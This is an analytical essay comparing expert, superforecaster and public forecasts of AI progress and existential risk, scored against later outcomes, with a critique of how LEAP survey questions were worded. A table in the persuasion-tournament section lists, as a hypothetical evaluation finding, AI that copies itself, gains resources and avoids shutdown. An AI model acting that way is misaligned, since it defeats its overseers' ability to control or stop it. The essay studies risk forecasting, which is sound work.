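The experts' forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters', but less accurate than always saying 50%. If we score the four results as yes-or-no questions, the experts' Brier score is about 0.58 and the superforecasters' about 0.82, while always saying 50% would have scored 0.25 (lower is better). Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the median date for the first Olympiad gold was 2030 among experts and 2035 among superforecasters.

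The experts also expected more spending on AI. Their median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by 2024 was $65 million, against $35 million for superforecasters. By one rough estimate, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in early 2023, cost about $60 million to train.

The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology because they expected faster change. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000.

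This makes the AI result harder to interpret. The AI experts may have known something about language models that superforecasters did not. Or specialists may simply expect their own technology to advance faster than outsiders do, because optimists are more likely to enter a field and pay more attention to its successes. Whether that optimism produced good forecasts would depend on whether the field was about to speed up or stall. The climate and AI experts were different people, so a few unusually optimistic individuals cannot explain both results, but a tendency common among specialists could. The AI experts' expectations for hydrogen would help separate these explanations. If they were no more hopeful about it than the superforecasters, it would be more likely that their AI forecasts reflected knowledge.

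The four results are also weaker evidence than they seem, because all four tests measure related abilities of the same family of systems. Anyone who underestimated language models would probably have missed all of them. The experts gave the four outcomes about 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 times the superforecasters' probabilities. If the outcomes were independent, we could multiply these ratios, and the evidence would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1. If the four results amount to a single surprise, the ratio is more like 2 or 4 to 1. That is not a strong reason to prefer the experts on next year's AI benchmarks, and the results of two climate questions count against preferring experts in general.

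### Estimates for 2100

Participants also estimated the chance of a catastrophe, meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and of extinction, which included any fall in population below 5,000. The table gives medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and from Rosenberg and colleagues. In the rows on AI and nuclear weapons, "experts" means experts on that subject.

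| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.55% | 0.074% |

Experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI in percentage points, but the ratio between their estimates of extinction risk was similar for AI and nuclear weapons. The experts' estimate was about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and more than seven times for nuclear weapons. People who gave high estimates for one threat also tended to give high estimates for the others. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from different general views of how fragile humanity is, and only part of it seems specific to AI.

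The debate barely changed these numbers. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the original hope was that combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill would produce forecasts both groups could accept. But few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants and even though they could earn money by persuading others.

The deadlock is odd if both sides were reasoning well. Someone who meets an informed, honest person with a very different estimate should usually adjust their own at least a little, because they have learned that the evidence can be read differently. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the deadlock is less puzzling if people were looking for evidence to confirm their views and felt freer to do so when no result would embarrass them. In support,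 it reports that the people most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried other participants were. The explanation should apply equally to confident sceptics. Superforecasters' median forecast for extinction from AI by 2030 was one in a million, which is too small for any ordinary track record to justify.

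The deadlock also had practical causes. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The teams talked mostly through written comments and had so many questions to cover that they debated few of them thoroughly. One participant, Peter McCluskey, wrote afterwards that he had forgotten how many smart people thought recent AI progress was mostly hype, and had not been ready to explain why he disagreed.

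### Can short-run accuracy tell us whom to trust?

The early questions have not yet shown whose long-range forecasts deserve more weight, which the organizers had hoped to learn from them. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of each long-run risk. The most accurate quarter of participants were not clearly more or less worried than the least accurate quarter.

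Skill and risk estimates could still be related, because a score from 38 questions is a noisy measure of skill. Suppose luck accounted for 70% of the variation in scores. A true correlation of 0.2 would then appear as about $0.2 \times \sqrt{0.3} = 0.11$. With 169 people, chance alone often produces correlations of up to 0.15 in either direction, so a modest relationship would probably have gone undetected.

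A larger difficulty is that the participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run questions. If two people both give an event a 30% chance, its outcome can't show whose forecasts for 2100 are better. The benchmark results do separate experts from superforecasters, but being an expert is not the same as being worried about AI, and fast progress on benchmarks is only one step in an argument for extinction.

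The payment scheme for distant questions produced another possible indicator. People who were better at predicting other participants' answers gave lower estimates of every risk, and superforecasters were better at this than experts. The two groups predicted experts' answers equally well, so the superforecasters' lead came from predicting other superforecasters, many of whom have discussed forecasts with each other for years. That lead may show only that they know their own community well.

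Even the outcome in 2100 would provide little evidence about which group forecast better. If humanity survives, that will favour the superforecasters' 0.38% over the AI experts' 3% by a ratio of only $0.9962 / 0.97$, or about 1.03 to 1. The next useful evidence comes in 2030, when another set of questions resolves. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists, which experts gave a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. Participants who do well on these questions will have shown skill over eight years instead of three, which is a better reason to trust their forecasts for 2100, although that horizon is still much longer.

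### Twenty-two people argue for eight weeks

Critics of the tournament suspected that the sceptics had never heard a good case for AI risk, or had not spent enough time on it. So in April and May 2023 the institute brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and other researchers familiar with AI, some of them recommended by Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

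The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each person had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarized each other's views and looked for events that might change their minds. By the end, each side could describe the other's main arguments fairly well, so simple misunderstanding probably does not explain the gap.

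Their central question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people or an economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after GPT-4. Real events seem to have influenced these six at least as much as the sceptics did.

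The organizers chose people from the two extremes, so the gap between 20% and 0.12% doesn't measure how much experts and superforecasters disagree in general. The selection also limits what we can conclude from how little the sceptics changed their minds. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, one reader argued that the case for AI risk is probably weak if careful forecasters can study it for weeks and remain unconvinced. Another replied that the organizers had picked these forecasters because they disagreed. That reply is fair, but the superforecasters in the XPT had hardly changed their minds either, and they weren't picked for their doubts about AI.

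Participants and organizers suggested about 250 events that could act as tests, nearly all with deadlines of 2030 or earlier. A good test could plausibly turn out either way, and its result would substantially change people's estimates. The table shows the median answers for five of these events. "Risk" means the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Concerned group's risk if it happens / does not | Sceptics' risk if it happens / does not |
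| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Leading AI safety researchers change their view of the risk | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Superforecasters change their view of the risk | 30% | 5% | 28% / 17% | 1% / 0.02% |
| War between major powers | 11.5% | 2% | 40% / 19% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
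| US economic growth averages over 4% | 25% | 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

The first event, a demonstration of dangerous abilities, was among the best for bringing the groups together. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said that such a demonstration would raise their estimate tenfold. Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning whether it had happened would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. Faster economic growth, often discussed as a sign of how powerful AI has become, would change neither group's median estimate.

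Each group would change its views most if people on its own side changed their minds. This may be sensible, since a trusted colleague's change of mind suggests important new evidence, but it may also be conformity.

The sceptics expected to change their estimates so little partly because those estimates were already very low. A consistent forecaster's present estimate must equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. Someone who says 0.1% therefore cannot think there is more than a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%, because $0.10 \times 1\%$ is already 0.1%. People with very low estimates should therefore seem stubborn whether or not they are right.

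The groups agreed much more about the distant future. Sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. Sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, to a broader set of harms from AI over the next thousand years, including the loss of half the population or very low well-being. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) cites this as a sign that even some sceptics see a real danger. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans by 2045 as the main force shaping the future, while the sceptics expected this by 2450.

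### Why the experts were more worried

Selection is the most obvious explanation, as it was for the early dates that AGI researchers gave for human-level AI. Suppose 10% of AI researchers think the risk is high, and they are nine times as likely as the rest to move into safety work. Then half of the people in safety work will think the risk is high, even if none of them has learned anything the other researchers don't know.

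The XPT's experts were more involved than its superforecasters in efforts to reduce existential risk. About 42% of the experts had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats AI risk as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In the previous year, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. Half of the experts left before the end, and those who stayed may have been even more committed to these causes.

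However, selection cannot be the whole explanation. AI Impacts' 2023 survey covered AI researchers in general, and their median estimate for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%, no lower than the XPT experts' 3%, though the question was broader. Specialists do not always give higher estimates for the danger they study. Tetlock's proliferation specialists, for example, gave lower odds of nuclear war within 25 years than generalists did. Selection also does not show who is right, because some people presumably entered the field after finding the arguments convincing. The superforecasters were selected too, mostly for their record on political and economic questions that closed within two years, where expecting little change is usually a good policy.

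The opposite explanation is that superforecasters relied too much on base rates. The sceptics in the follow-up started from the view that the world usually changes slowly and that killing everyone would take many unlikely steps. The concerned group started from a different precedent, the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. They also argued that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. Historical evidence can't show which starting point is better, because nobody has been able to observe more intelligent species arriving and count how often the less intelligent ones survived.

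Long chains of reasoning magnify such differences. If a catastrophe requires five steps and someone gives each a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the total is $0.7^5$, or about 17%. Someone who gives each step 25% ends up with about 0.1%. Those totals are close to the two groups' actual answers, though the groups might consider their disagreement about any single step fairly ordinary.

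The benchmark results suggest that superforecasters put too much weight on slow change when forecasting AI. In a survey after the tournament, they gave only a 13% chance that AGI, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labor or transform the economy as much, would exist by 2070. The median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 among superforecasters who answered the survey was 0.225%, and it rose to 1% if they assumed AGI by 2070. A reader who generally trusts their judgment but thinks AGI is much more likely than they did would therefore put the risk closer to 1%. Slow timelines explain only part of the gap between superforecasters and AI experts, though, because the experts gave 6% on the same assumption.

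The small number of AI experts is another reason for doubt. There were 32 at the start, and only about 20 answered the survey after the tournament. Their median forecast for extinction from AI was 2% instead of 3%, and a handful of different volunteers could have moved it by another point or two. The gap between the groups is too wide for the small sample to fully explain, but the expert median is too imprecise to represent the views of AI experts in general.

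Experts and superforecasters disagreed less about what should be done. When asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. One sceptic in the follow-up wrote that policies should be the same whether the chance of AI killing 60% of humanity is 1% or 25%.

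## Forecasts of AI progress in 2025 and 2026

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and AI experts both underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. At the end of 2024, a group that expected much faster progress recorded forecasts for 2025. Their forecasts were close on most benchmarks, but they badly misjudged how much money AI companies would earn and how much the public would worry about the technology.

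### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, ran the survey with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They promoted it on Twitter, by newsletter and through their networks. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people answered between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025. Epoch AI, a research organization, analysed the results and found that 73% of respondents said they had some professional or academic experience in AI. Only about 15% of all respondents had more than five years of it.

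Half of the respondents expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, whereas the published researchers AI Impacts surveyed in December 2024 gave 2042. Three-quarters of the respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, above 10%. The respondents resemble the AI safety community more than the AI field, and many of them would not count as domain experts in a stricter study.

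The first five questions each asked respondents to predict the best score on a benchmark by the end of 2025. RE-Bench contains open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that an expert's reference solution gets 1. SWE-bench Verified uses real software bugs, Cybench uses tasks from hacking competitions, OSWorld uses everyday computer chores, and FrontierMath uses very hard mathematics problems. Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result.

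| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that contained the outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

The median forecast missed by 7 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 13 on OSWorld. The no-change baseline, which individual participants in the 2022 tournament had failed to beat, would have missed by 26 and 48. Averaged over the five benchmarks, 81% of the forecasters' ranges contained the outcome, almost exactly the 80% intended. The UK experts who forecast COVID-19 in 2020 had been far more overconfident. However, fewer than 40% of the people who answered each benchmark question gave a valid range, and those who did may have been the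 more careful forecasters.

The near-perfect result on FrontierMath involved some luck. Partway through the survey, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24%, more than the median respondent had until then expected for the end of 2025. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high after it. Pooling the two groups gives the 40% in the table.

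The forecasts were furthest off on Cybench, a hacking test. The organizers told respondents that the best score so far was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had measured 45%. That 10-point error is half the size of the final miss. Some respondents also expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, and others didn't extrapolate the trend.

The outcomes are uncertain, so small differences between forecast and outcome mean little. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven tasks, and two newer models that might have scored higher had not been tested on it. OSWorld's developers changed most of its tasks in July 2025.

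### Revenue, public concern and risk ratings

The other questions were about AI's effects outside the benchmarks. Annualized revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by 12. The risk ratings come from OpenAI's "preparedness framework", which the company used to rate how dangerous its models could be before it added safeguards.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
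| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |
| Cybersecurity risk rated medium or higher | Low | 60% chance | Yes |
| Model autonomy risk rated medium or higher | Low | 65% chance | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk rated high | Medium | 30% chance | Yes |
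| Persuasion risk rated high | Medium | 40% chance | Not settled |

Revenue was almost double the median forecast, and only 58% of the respondents' 80% ranges contained it. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion that used an OpenAI number from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the true total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure. Applying the same multiple to $6.4 billion gives about $22 billion, which would have closed roughly 40% of the gap between the median forecast and actual revenue. The rest was forecasting error, because revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year and many respondents had written that they expected it to double or triple.

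The respondents' forecasts of public concern were less accurate than the no-change baseline. Repeating the 2024 figure would have given an error of about 0.2 percentage points, while the median forecast was off by 1.4. Some respondents expected job losses and safety fears to push the number up sharply. Epoch AI suspects that many others just picked a small round number, which seems likely to me.

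The risk ratings are harder to judge. On the three questions that have been resolved, the median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as always saying 50%. That average depends almost entirely on the question about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI replaced its framework in April 2025, dropping persuasion as a category and redefining the biological and chemical one. In May, Binksmith and colleagues wrote that neither the persuasion question nor the question about these threats could be settled. The final results still count the threats question as a "yes". Epoch AI explains that GPT-5.2 seems to have met the original standard, which included giving meaningfully better help to people with only basic training. Without that question, the average Brier score is 0.14, comfortably better than chance.

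The evidence that the respondents forecast real-world effects badly comes mainly from two numbers. They underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern, so they had not simply exaggerated AI's importance. Epoch AI thinks they did worse outside the benchmarks partly because good data to extrapolate from was scarcer. That could explain the revenue error, since they had only a handful of press reports and one outdated total, but not the error on public concern, which Gallup reports monthly and which had barely moved.

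### Short timelines, long timelines and experience

People who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later were about equally accurate in forecasting the benchmarks. On a leaderboard where scores ran from about −6 to 2, the early group averaged −0.014 and the later group 0.059, a difference that chance could easily produce ($p = 0.39$). The early group gave higher benchmark forecasts, but this apparently did not reduce its accuracy much.

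Respondents who gave later dates for human-level AI predicted the benchmarks just as well as those who gave earlier ones. This weakens an inference in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, which says that 2030, the respondents' median date, is "naively" on track because they were about right on benchmarks. The same reasoning would support the later dates too. Two people can agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about human-level AI if they disagree about how much the benchmarks measure. The 2022 tournament had the same problem, because the participants most and least worried about AI gave similar short-run forecasts.

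Binksmith and colleagues also planned to compare AI experts with non-experts. They charted the forecasts by years of experience, but in the published results they compared scores only by timelines, so we can't tell from the survey whether experience in AI helped.

The leaderboard hints that experience in forecasting AI may help. Three staff members of the AI Futures Project who shared their names came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, all in the top tenth. Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on AI forecasting for years, came third. All four forecast AI professionally, which is closer to the skill being tested than building AI is. But four people are a small sample, those who did well may have been more willing to be named, and the AI Futures Project helped write the questions.

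Cotra placed third in this survey but still made large errors. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra reports forecasting too high on every benchmark except FrontierMath and predicting revenue of about $17 billion, which was off by almost half.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began a larger and more varied survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which it asks the same people new questions roughly every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's white paper, describes a panel of 339 experts, who answer alongside about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the US public. Most of the public participants had been especially engaged in earlier research, and the institute reweights their answers to match the national population.

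The 277 experts who replied in the second round, in August and September 2025, were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 think-tank researchers, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). An economist among them is a specialist when forecasting employment but closer to a generalist when forecasting a mathematics result.

The table gives median forecasts from several rounds, except for the last row, which gives the share of each group holding an opinion.

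| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of sales of recently approved US drugs that AI-discovered drugs will make up in 2040 | 25% | 45% | 15% |
| World capacity of very large data centres at the end of 2030 | 92 GW | 86 GW | 83 GW |
| Year when AI first completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Expect AI to affect the US positively over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

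Experts and superforecasters usually give similar answers. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that when the two groups differed, experts tended to expect more progress, as they had in 2022. The drug and software questions are exceptions. The public often expects slower change than either group, but agrees with the experts on some questions, such as AI's electricity use.

Forecasts often differ more within a group than between groups. Asked what share of papers in physics, materials science and medicine would involve AI in 2030, the middle half of the experts gave answers from 15% to 50%. The median forecast was about 30% among experts and 21% among the public.

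### Timelines in spring 2026

In April and May 2026, the panel forecast when AGI would exist. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. AGI counts as having arrived when more than half of the panel agrees that it has.

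The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it does, a median year of 2050. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047. The condition is easy to miss. An 80% chance of AGI this century and an even chance of its coming by 2050 if it comes at all make only a 40% chance by 2050. The experts put three-quarters of the conditional probability before 2065, so their overall chance would pass 50% somewhere in the late 2050s. (This treats the medians as the views of one typical expert, which is only roughly right.)

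The panel had not answered this AGI question before, so there are no earlier forecasts to compare its dates with. The evidence of a change comes from a question about AI's importance by 2040, which the panel first answered in summer 2025. That question uses a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which 7 is the technology of a decade, such as credit cards, 8 the technology of a century, such as electricity, and 9 the technology of a millennium, such as agriculture.

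| Average expected level, same people both times | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts, which halved the gap between the groups. In 2022, months of debate had barely changed either group's estimates of the risk from AI. Nine months of AI news seem to have moved forecasts more, though on a milder question. Still, about 74% of individuals stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than that. Much of the shift therefore came from a modest majority of the people who moved more than a point.

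### LEAP forecasts that events have overtaken

The institute's published accuracy scores come from *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which covers forecasts made in 2022. LEAP has no comparable scores yet, but a few of its forecasts can already be checked against what happened.

One forecast concerns the "time horizon" that METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimates for each model. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. When the spring 2026 survey opened on April 20, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview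 of Anthropic's Mythos model.

METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, gives horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. That figure can't directly answer the panel's question because it is for 50% success on a new, harder set of tasks. The report also estimates that horizons double about every 3.6 months. If the 80% horizon had kept that pace after May, it would have passed eight hours in October 2026, whereas the superforecasters had forecast 2028 and the experts 2030. This extrapolation could be off by a good deal, but the median forecasts for the end of 2026 look too low on any plausible reading.

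The panel also underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), the programming benchmark. A model scored 33% soon after the panel had forecast that level for 2030, and the median expert's forecast for 2026 was 14%. The error looks smaller when counted in problems solved. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's post pointed out that the relevant set had 15 problems, so 33% means five of them and 14% means about two.

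### The Millennium Prize forecast

In summer 2025 the panel also forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for a solution to each of these seven mathematical problems since 2000. The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters, the public and each category of expert gave similar forecasts.

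Mint's *OpenAI says it has solved a millennium prize problem* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem on the motion of fluids. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of computer-checkable code. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) reports that two independent groups confirmed it the next day.

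If the question resolves as "yes", a 10% forecast for 2027 scores 0.81, far worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. The panel's forecasts for the first two dates are close to the base rate. One of the seven problems had been solved in 25 years, which implies about a 4% chance of a solution each year. At that rate, the chance of another solution was about 9% by the end of 2027 and about 19% by the end of 2030. Many of the more sceptical panelists cited this record. The more confident ones cited AI's success in mathematics competitions and a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that one problem was 12 to 18 months from a solution. A different company solved that problem, Navier–Stokes, about 20 months after the statement.

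The base rate was a poor guide here because what produced solutions had changed, although it would have improved many of the forecasts in earlier studies. The confident panelists did not necessarily reason better, since companies' predictions about their own work are often wrong and a forecaster who believed all of them would have a bad record.

The question may also be hard to resolve. One panelist read the criteria as requiring a contribution that probably could not have been made without AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that mathematicians are still checking a rival 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If it holds up, a strict judge could argue that AI was not needed. Scientific American reports that the Navier–Stokes proof solves the problem as written but that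 some experts may see it as using a loophole. Several panelists gave low odds because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award, and International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that the Clay Institute has not decided whether to pay. If LEAP waited for a prize, the answer for 2027 would be "no", and the 10% forecast would get an excellent score of 0.01. I think "yes" is a much more natural reading, since the panel was asked about solving a problem, not winning a prize.

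Later forecasts were no better. According to Understanding AI, superforecasters gave only a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026, and the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035. That question is stricter, because the AI must work independently and a peer-reviewed journal must publish the proof.

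### Biology experts and a virology test

*Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2025, found that biology experts and superforecasters made a similar error: both groups expected AI to match specialists on a virology test later than it did. Epoch AI connects this with the AI Digest respondents giving only a 30% chance to a higher rating for biological and other weapons risks.

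It isn't obvious who the domain expert is on such a question. A virologist knows how hard the test is but may have little idea how fast AI is improving, while a machine-learning researcher may follow AI progress closely without knowing how hard the test is. Tao's date for the Riemann hypothesis suggests that even deep knowledge of a task may not help much in predicting when a machine will do it. But LEAP's Millennium forecasts provide no evidence that knowing about AI would have helped more, because LEAP's computer scientists were about as cautious as everyone else.

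### Were nearly all forecasts too slow?

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Developments they expected in six months tended to take six to 18. Todd's own forecasts from March 2025, which critics had called hype, also underestimated progress.

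As with the AI Impacts milestones, looking only at what AI has already achieved exaggerates how much the forecasts underestimated progress. Events in 2026 could show that the LEAP panel's forecast for a Millennium problem by 2040 was too pessimistic, but if it was too optimistic, that won't be clear until 2040. So most of the panel's known misses would be underestimates even if its forecasts were well calibrated overall.

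The AI Digest survey avoids this problem because all its questions closed on the same day, and its benchmark forecasts were too high in some cases and too low in others. Some of the boldest forecasts also predicted faster progress than occurred. AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, predicted a top SWE-bench Verified score of 85% by mid-2025, but the actual top score was 74.5%. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that overall progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which its staff later raised to about 75%. So I think actual progress in 2025 fell between the LEAP panel's forecasts and AI 2027's, fairly close to what the AI Digest respondents predicted.

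Cotra's forecasts for 2025 were too high on most benchmarks, but the early evidence for 2026 points to faster progress. Cotra predicted a 50% METR time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026 and a score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. By November, METR had reported 27 hours on its new tasks, and Epoch AI had put the index at 174.

### Test scores and useful work

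Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks are a poor guide to what AI can do at work, which would make good benchmark forecasts less useful. Benchmark designers choose tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, which leaves out much of the messiness of ordinary jobs. Naam compares METR's estimates with data from inside OpenAI and Google and finds that AI handles much shorter tasks at those companies than METR estimates. The length of task that AI could do at OpenAI with 80% success also grew more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

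OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents completed, without help, about 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The best models METR has tested succeed about half the time on tasks of up to 27 hours. This is a gap of roughly sevenfold or more in task length, which is large enough to matter even though the two sets of tasks are not matched and OpenAI's staff may give AI the jobs they find hardest.

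Yet the OpenAI figure had doubled from 23% in March, so the work AI can do there is expanding quickly, even if it lags behind the tests. Revenue in 2025 also grew faster than people with very aggressive views of AI had predicted. Regulation and physical limits may hold back other uses for longer. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a LEAP superforecaster compares AI's abilities to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly. He expects driverless cars to spread more slowly than the average expert does, because each city has its own rules.

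## How wording and resolution rules change the answers

When the Forecasting Research Institute published the first LEAP results in November 2025, it reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. In that scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, compresses years of research into days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer. But the survey had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best match for the progress that had occurred, not how likely each scenario was. The average answers were 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves about 49% for moderate.

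### A share of votes reported as a probability

Suppose a panelist is 51% sure that progress will be rapid, and expects the result to be so clear that everyone on the panel will agree about it. The share choosing "rapid" would then be either 100% or zero. The panelist should answer 100% if they read the question as asking for the most likely share, and 51% if they read it as asking for the probability-weighted average. If their confidence falls to 49%, the first answer drops to zero, while the second drops only to 49%.

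Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, gives the example of a question asking what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain volcano has erupted. Someone who thinks an eruption is 51% likely could sensibly answer 100%.

The better answer depends on the scoring rule. If the penalty is the squared gap between the forecast share and the actual one, the average penalty is 0.25 for answering 51% and 0.49 for answering 100%. If the penalty is the plain gap, 100% is slightly better. The blogger titotal, whose *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* analyses the error, reports that LEAP uses squared gaps. So if the panel were unanimous and the panelists worked out the best answer, the institute's original reading would have been correct.

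Neither condition is likely to hold. Panels disagree, and a panelist who expects disagreement has to allow for it. Let $p$ be the chance of rapid progress, $a$ the share who will choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and $b$ the share who will choose it anyway if progress is not. The best answer under LEAP's rule is

$$p \times a + (1-p) \times b$$

A panelist who puts $a$ at 90% and $b$ at 20% would answer 23% if they thought rapid progress was about 4% likely. One who puts them at 60% and 5% would give the same answer if they thought it was about 33% likely. The published 23% fits both sets of beliefs, and the survey had no questions about $a$ or $b$.

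Probably few panelists did this calculation. The scenarios take up three and a half pages, and the question isn't repeated at the end. The institute also described the question in three ways. In the questionnaire it asked for a share of panelists, in a footnote to the report it referred to the probability that panelists would choose each scenario, and in the main text it gave the probability of the scenario itself. titotal notes that one respondent, a superforecaster, admitted to misreading the question. If others did too, the 23% averages answers to different questions, and what the experts believed can't be calculated from it.

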